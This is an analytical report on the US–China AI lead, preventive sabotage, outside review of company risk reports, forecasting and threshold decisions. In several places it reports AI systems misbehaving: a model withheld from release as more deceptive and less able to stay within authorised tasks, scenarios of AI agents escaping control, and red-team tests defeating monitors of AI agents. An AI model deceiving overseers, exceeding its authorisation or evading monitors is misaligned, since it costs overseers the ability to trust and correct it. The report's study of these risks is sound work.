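Anthropic hopes that stricter controls and less distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If China is three months behind at the end of 2026 and American progress stays steady, China would have to progress at about 63 percent of the American pace to be 12 months behind two years later, and at only about 13 percent to be 24 months behind. A 12-month lead looks possible if the controls work, but a 24-month lead would require Chinese progress to almost stop.

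### RAND's five problems

A lead matters much more for some dangers than for others. Mitre's testimony, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, describes five national security problems that AGI could create.

| Problem | Example | Importance of a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that disables the victim's ability to strike back in cyberspace | High, because even a short lead might be enough |
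| Systemic shifts | Large numbers of cheap weapons outweigh a few precise ones | Moderate, because fast adoption matters more |
| Empowered nonexperts | An AI "malicious mentor" teaches an amateur to write destructive malware | Low, because an older model might be good enough |
| Artificial entities | An AI system escapes human control and pursues its own aims | Low, although a race to lead makes mistakes more likely |
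| Instability | A government attacks because it thinks a rival is about to dominate | Depends on what leaders believe about the lead |

The distinction between wonder weapons and systemic shifts is particularly useful here, although Mitre doesn't rank the problems by how much they depend on a lead. A government facing a possible wonder weapon needs to know whether its rival is three months ahead, and in which field. If the danger is a systemic shift, factories, training and budgets over several years are better evidence than the latest test scores.

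*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides wonder weapons into two kinds. A weapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure but left its nuclear forces intact would give "subnuclear dominance". One that also removed the threat of nuclear retaliation would give a "strategic monopoly", and only that would be decisive against every rival.

### The case that small leads decide

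Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes these results to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

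He thinks superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) could drive a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's. It might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could launch. Robot factories would build the weapons, so the leader would have more equipment as well as better designs.

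If military technology advances at ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. A one-year lead equals ten years, and a three-month lead equals two and a half. For a three-month lead to match the coalition's, military technology would have to advance at 80 to 120 times the ordinary pace. The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained its soldiers to use them, and it would not have won in 100 hours if it had only designed them.

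Aschenbrenner separately argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and this argument depends less on factories. If AI research accelerates very quickly, a few months could separate human-level AI from far superior AI, which the leader might use to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking. The reasoning is similar in the scenario *AI 2027*, where the leading American company is only about two months ahead of a Chinese rival. AI has made algorithmic research about 50 times as fast, so those two months are equivalent to more than eight years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

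Pruet and colleagues add that a lead could be broad, because models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. The group that reaches one important threshold first may therefore reach many of them first. A rival would then have to defend against several new abilities at once.

### The case that leads fade or fail to convert

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a rival three months behind in AI has years to catch up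 before the leader has reorganised its army.

The argument is strong for drone fleets but weak for cyber operations, where an attacker can use a new model almost at once. Evidence from 2026 fits this division, since AI changed the search for software flaws within months, while agents still needed help with much ordinary office work.

The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI will neither make a disarming nuclear strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence, for much the same reasons as Winter-Levy and Lalwani. He argues that even a state with an enormous advantage in wealth and conventional weapons still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This argument would hold even if adoption were fast. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or to turn societies against themselves.

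His argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. It also doesn't rule out the side with the lead stealing secrets, damaging an economy or winning a limited war. An analyst should therefore specify whom the lead would be decisive against and what the side with the lead would want from them.

For now, the sceptics have the better case that a lead would not be decisive against nuclear-armed rivals. Six to fourteen months of ordinary AI progress is far less than the lead in the Gulf War comparison, and the slowest steps in building weapons have barely changed. In a purely digital contest, a lead of that size could matter a great deal, because it is longer than the time many organisations have to prepare. A pace multiplier of ten would turn the same calendar gap into three to six years of ordinary progress, so this judgment needs revising whenever the estimated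 pace changes.

### When a trailing state gains by attacking

A state that expects to fall permanently behind may consider a preventive attack on the leader's AI projects. Pruet and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In the gradual case, AI's benefits grow smoothly with the resources spent on it, so a state that is behind can tolerate the loss from waiting and would lose more by starting a war. In the abrupt case, a small increase in resources gives the leader a decisive advantage, and waiting may be the worse choice.

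Suppose that an attack costs the trailing state 30 units through retaliation and lost trade. If it waits, it loses 10 units in the gradual case and 100 in the abrupt case. It doesn't know which case it is in, and gives the abrupt one a probability of *p*. Its expected loss from waiting is 10 + 90*p*. If an attack has a chance *q* of stopping the leader's project for good, and otherwise changes nothing, attacking is better when:

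*q* × (10 + 90*p*) > 30

| Chance that an attack would work | Attacking pays if the abrupt case is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 30% | Never |

A state could therefore have reason to attack even if it thought the abrupt case unlikely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to discourage an attack, each of which changes a different number in the example. The leader can protect its data centres. If that halves the chance of success from 100 to 50 percent, attacking is worthwhile only if the trailing state thinks the abrupt case more likely than not. The leader can also threaten retaliation, and doubling what the trailing state loses by attacking, to 60 units, has the same effect. Or it can offer to share technology. If that reduced the loss in the abrupt case from 100 units to 50, an attack certain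 to succeed would be worthwhile only if the probability of the abrupt case were above 50 percent.

The probability in this calculation is a belief, which may be wrong. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state is less likely to attack if it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's progress. Sarah Kreps therefore sees the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and a close race gives both sides more reason to hide what they have. A fast race without openness would combine the uncertainty Kreps fears with the neglect of safety and security Brundage describes.

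Pruet and colleagues place jagged, or "spiky", AI between the gradual and abrupt cases. This case most closely matches the models of late 2026, which made sudden gains in hacking and mathematics. A trailing state might fear an abrupt loss in cyberspace and only gradual losses elsewhere, which would give it a reason to protect its networks before it considered any bombing.

Two Cold War cases are somewhat reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although the fear of falling behind or losing a monopoly was real.

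### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep the peace through the threat of attack. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be decisive, but they reject his conclusion that the United States should race to get it first. They argue that China would sabotage an American project before it could succeed, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

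The main target would be a project that hands AI research over entirely to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Rivals would fear the project whether its owner kept control of the AI or lost it.

The threatened attacks form a ladder:

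1. Spies read a developer's messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Saboteurs steal the model's weights, secretly spoil training or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the lower steps would usually be enough and that defence is impractical. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

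The length of the lead affects how well the threat of sabotage works. A rival might erase a three-month lead by spoiling one training run, but it would have to keep sabotaging the leader successfully for two years to erase the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. A longer lead would make American AI harder to hold back by sabotage, but it would also give China a stronger motive to try before the lead grew.

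**Visibility** is a serious weakness of the proposal because a rival has to recognise a dangerous project before it is too late. Pruet and colleagues warn that important advances inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" to see from outside. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's pace. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking at commercial and military secrets.

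Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complies. Espionage could plausibly reveal that a company was automating its research, but it is less likely to reveal whether the next model will be abruptly better, which the company itself may not know. The AI inspectors would help more, but they don't exist yet, and both sides would have to trust them.

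Mueller notes that without **attribution**, or knowing who carried out an attack, a state can't credibly threaten to punish cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations. Secret sabotage may also fail to deter, because a developer that blames a software bug will start training again. If 15 of every 100 large training runs went badly wrong by accident and rivals sabotaged another five, a developer that blamed a rival for every failure would be wrong three times out of four.

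Hendrycks and colleagues see this uncertainty as partly an advantage, since sabotage that looks like an accident causes little diplomatic damage. They want each side's willingness to sabotage to be common knowledge, even when individual attacks stay secret. That might discourage a company from starting a dangerous project, but it would also make every unexplained failure look suspicious. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that attacks whose source is hard to trace could lead to conflict between great powers.

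Limited sabotage could escalate into war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues would have states agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and suggest that rivals could eventually share switches that turn off each other's projects. They see the standoff as temporary and think it gives states a reason to accept inspections, so that they can develop better AI without provoking an attack.

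These measures would make sabotage safer between governments that already communicate well. They would help less in the abrupt case, where a rival has to act early, when its evidence is weakest, or risk acting too late. A leader that expects sabotage also has reason to spread its work across ordinary data centres, which makes the work harder to detect and exposes more civilian services to an attack. The threat of sabotage is most credible against a single enormous, visible project, which a developer may never need to build if it can make progress with better algorithms on existing chips.

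## Checking the assessment and reporting it

A government may attack needlessly if it overestimates a rival's AI lead, or prepare too late if it underestimates that lead. Before anyone acts on an assessment, people who didn't write it should check the evidence, compare its forecasts with others and find out whether officials would know how to respond.

### The rules for outside review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is still developing them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy lets it remove passages from the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or avoid spreading dangerous information.

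Anthropic must get an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though the results may stay private. It must also get one if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusion. Anthropic's leaders or the trust decide whether the redactions do this, although at least 200 employees see the full text and could object. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its evidence, reasoning and redactions.

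Anthropic's declaration of 10 November exposed an ambiguity in the rule about redacted reports. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall pace and on future models. No existing model has crossed the threshold, so the rule, read literally, doesn't yet apply. But the policy separately lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for that threshold, so the company would have trouble defending refusing such a review.

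### METR's review of May 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

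METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent. Five of the 16 participants initially chose another answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

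METR also rejected Anthropic's reasoning that the absence of full automation was enough to show that the risk was low. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, research might still speed up enormously.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the evidence didn't support it. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field. That was enough for Opus 4.6, but a company deciding whether to release its next model won't have months of public use to rely on, so it needs an argument that works before release. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 percent, along with earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of algorithms.

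### METR's review of November 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document from August, still rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that the company held this rating with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests had stopped distinguishing between models. The commentary also notes Anthropic's disclosure that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons.

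METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was partly about wording. The public version put the speedup from AI at less than twofold, but the private version, Brinsa reports, added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

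The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not show how close the company was to the threshold or how easily it could already have crossed it.

The review also appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so the best models' time horizons may have doubled by the time the public learned that the July models were a possible concern. A yearly audit would be far too slow at this pace.

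### Redactions and vetoes

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's May review and an October review of a different danger. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company neither blocked nor redacted their work, and that METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. An unused veto can still affect a review, because a reviewer may avoid criticism that might prevent publication.

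For its November assessment of the pace of research, METR had much better access, but readers saw less of what it learned. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR partly made up for this by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

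Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. The second reason is serious, since a public account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help every other developer do the same. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a second reviewer or a government that could keep it confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

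Reviewers can also check whether a company has left out something important. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report on sabotage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the company disclosed in August. But his favourable view assumed that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version can't check.

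### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

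An assessor who works with several companies can compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month, so differences between the companies were less likely to reflect changes in the technology between assessments.

Outsiders can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR's *Updates* describes two such tests. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new weaknesses. Such tests are especially convincing because a successful attack is hard to dismiss.

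The arrangement has its own risks. METR relies on donations, but AI companies give it tokens and free access to their models, and a company could withdraw its cooperation after a harsh review. Assessors also become targets for spies. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks the evidence has to be public so that researchers can develop standards. A recent voluntary accord with the White House illustrates her worry. Six companies agreed to hire outside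 auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later.

### Checking forecasts

Predictions in an assessment need another kind of check, because reviewers can't inspect evidence from the future. METR's pilot survey on the effects of faster AI research included only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Groups this small are better for exploring why people disagree than for finding a reliable average. If the fourth lowest of eight answers is 10 percent and the fifth is 40 percent, the median is 25 percent, even though nobody gave that answer. Replacing one person who answered above 40 percent with someone who answered below 10 percent would lower the median to 10 percent at most.

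Conditional questions help show where forecasters disagree. Each hypothetical forecaster below estimates the chance that the pace of AI research doubles by 2028, and the chance that a major cyber disaster follows if it does.

| Forecaster | Chance of doubling | Chance of disaster after a doubling | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| B | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 3% |

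B and C agree on the final figure, but for different reasons. New evidence that the pace of research had doubled would bring B's figure close to A's but hardly change C's. C would need evidence about cyber defence to revise the figure much.

Conditional questions might also narrow the gap between expert panels and laboratory staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as the likely year for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who answered its survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These predictions are compatible, because a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry wouldn't show that AI could also run a school or a court case.

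Staff at AI companies also see unreleased models and internal data, which gives them an advantage in short-term forecasts. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join these companies, and staff who own shares profit if others agree. Superforecasters often start from how quickly similar changes happened in the past. This protects them from hype but can make them slow to recognise a change without a good precedent.

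Recent results favour the people who expected faster progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was well above Ryan Greenblatt's forecast, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. This doesn't show that the staff are right about 2030. An analyst can compare the groups by asking both the same short-range questions and giving each answer a Brier score:

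score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If staff give an event an 80 percent chance and the panel gives it 20 percent, staff score 0.04 and the panel scores 0.64 when it happens, and the scores are reversed when it doesn't. After several dozen questions, the analyst would have some basis for trusting one group more, at least over the next year.

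### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Even an accurate warning is of little use if officials don't know how to respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each exercise lasts two hours and involves ten to sixteen people, who take part without preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players represent the interests of their offices without imitating the people who hold them.

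RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times with different players. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and the government can't work out who is responsible. The players discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response to the president. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer networks.

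The players got stuck on attribution. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A strike on China, for example, would make it much harder to cooperate with China against an AI system that threatened both countries. Even after the players knew the cause, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far.

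They wanted three things in place before such a crisis. The first was a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, which would probably need help from AI companies because most of the experts work there. The second was backup communications and infrastructure that would survive the attack. The third was a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, including robots. They thought the United States had neither this plan nor the means to carry it out.

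These exercises can't show how likely a robot insurgency is. RAND decided how far the agents had spread, so the players' pessimism partly reflects the scenario. They also don't test whether the players' ideas would work, or how real officials would behave with lives at stake. Smith and colleagues plan to compare many more runs before judging which policies are best. The requests for faster attribution and a response plan are more useful evidence, because they identify gaps that a government can check for today.

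RAND could learn more by changing one fact between groups. If it told half of them the attacker's identity at the start, it could compare the groups to see how much of the difficulty came from attribution. It could also give some groups a confident but false attribution to see whether they asked for evidence before recommending retaliation.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible worlds of 2030. These ranged from one in which AI had barely improved to one in which a superintelligence had escaped human control. The participants deliberately set aside how likely each scenario was and asked what their governments would need if it occurred. A policy that helps in several scenarios, such as stronger cyber defence, is a good choice even when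 people can't agree on the odds. An analyst who reports such an exercise should explain that having five scenarios doesn't mean each has a 20 percent chance.

### Reporting the result

A phrase such as "the model poses a moderate cyber risk" could mean that the model has mediocre hacking ability, that few people will misuse it, or that the damage would be limited. A minister would need to respond differently in each case. Analysts should report ability, likelihood and consequence separately, and state how confident they are in each estimate.

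| Part | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model broke into 12 of 40 undefended test networks without help | High, because two teams repeated the test |
| Likelihood | There is a 20 to 40 percent chance that criminals will use it to break into a hospital within a year | Low, because nobody knows how many groups will try |
| Consequence | A successful attack would probably stop planned operations for one to three weeks | Moderate, because earlier attacks provide some evidence |

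Confidence is different from likelihood. A forecaster can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but a 50 percent chance that a new model can disable a power grid may be little more than a guess, and one good test could move it to 5 or 95 percent. Reporting low confidence lets the minister know that another test may be worth paying for.

The analyst also needs a verdict for evidence that doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and a few weeks later it rated Astra Critical. "Cannot rule out" is a different finding from "has crossed" or "has not crossed", and it should have its own response.

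A simple calculation shows how often this verdict is justified. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the upper limit on its success rate at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 30 failures, the success rate could still be about 10 percent, and it takes 300 failures to lower that limit to 1 percent. The approximation is less accurate for very small tests, such as Irregular's, in which Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. For challenges of that kind, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 35 percent.

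A company could misuse the verdict by applying it to every model or by letting it stand for years. To prevent this, the analyst should name the missing evidence, say what result would change the verdict, and set a date for the next decision.

### Declaring too early or too late

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If it hasn't, full precautions would lose 10 units in money and missed benefits. If it has, going without them would cause 90 units of harm. Declaring that the model has crossed the threshold has an expected loss of 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 units, compared with 0.15 × 90, or 13.5 units, for declaring that it hasn't. Declaring the threshold crossed is therefore better, although the declaration will probably be wrong.

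The analyst could also order more tests. Suppose they cost 2 units, catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that 40 percent of the harm, or of the waste from unneeded precautions, would occur before the results arrive.

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Declare that the model hasn't crossed the threshold | 13.5 |
| Test it, with no precautions in the meantime | 9.5 |
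| Declare that it has crossed the threshold | 8.5 |
| Test it, with full precautions in the meantime | 7.5 |

The last option has the lowest total loss, and a verdict of "cannot rule out" should normally lead to it. The loss is 2 units for the tests, 3.9 for unnecessary precautions and 1.6 for harm from dangerous models that the tests miss. Testing without precautions is worse than an immediate declaration, because a dangerous model stays in use until the results arrive.

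The best decision also depends on whose losses count. Without further tests, precautions are worthwhile for society as a whole if the chance of danger is above 10 percent. A company that pays for all the precautions but would suffer only a third of the harm should, if it considers only its own losses, wait until the chance exceeds 25 percent. At 15 percent, it could honestly calculate that it should take no precautions. This is a good reason for an outside body to choose the numbers, or at least to see them.

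The example leaves out the harm from false alarms. Officials who spend heavily on several warnings that come to nothing may ignore the next one. A temporary verdict with an end date damages an analyst's reputation less than a firm declaration that turns out to be wrong.

### What findings have led companies to do

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because of its own safety tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision did not hold up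 its releases for long.

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also each reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after models misbehaved in a series of incidents.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, but the policy didn't automatically require a delay. The delay is therefore weak evidence that thresholds can stop a company that wants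 to continue.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals can keep training. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time. If the company used the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let a thief copy its next model, the delay could be worth far more than three days.
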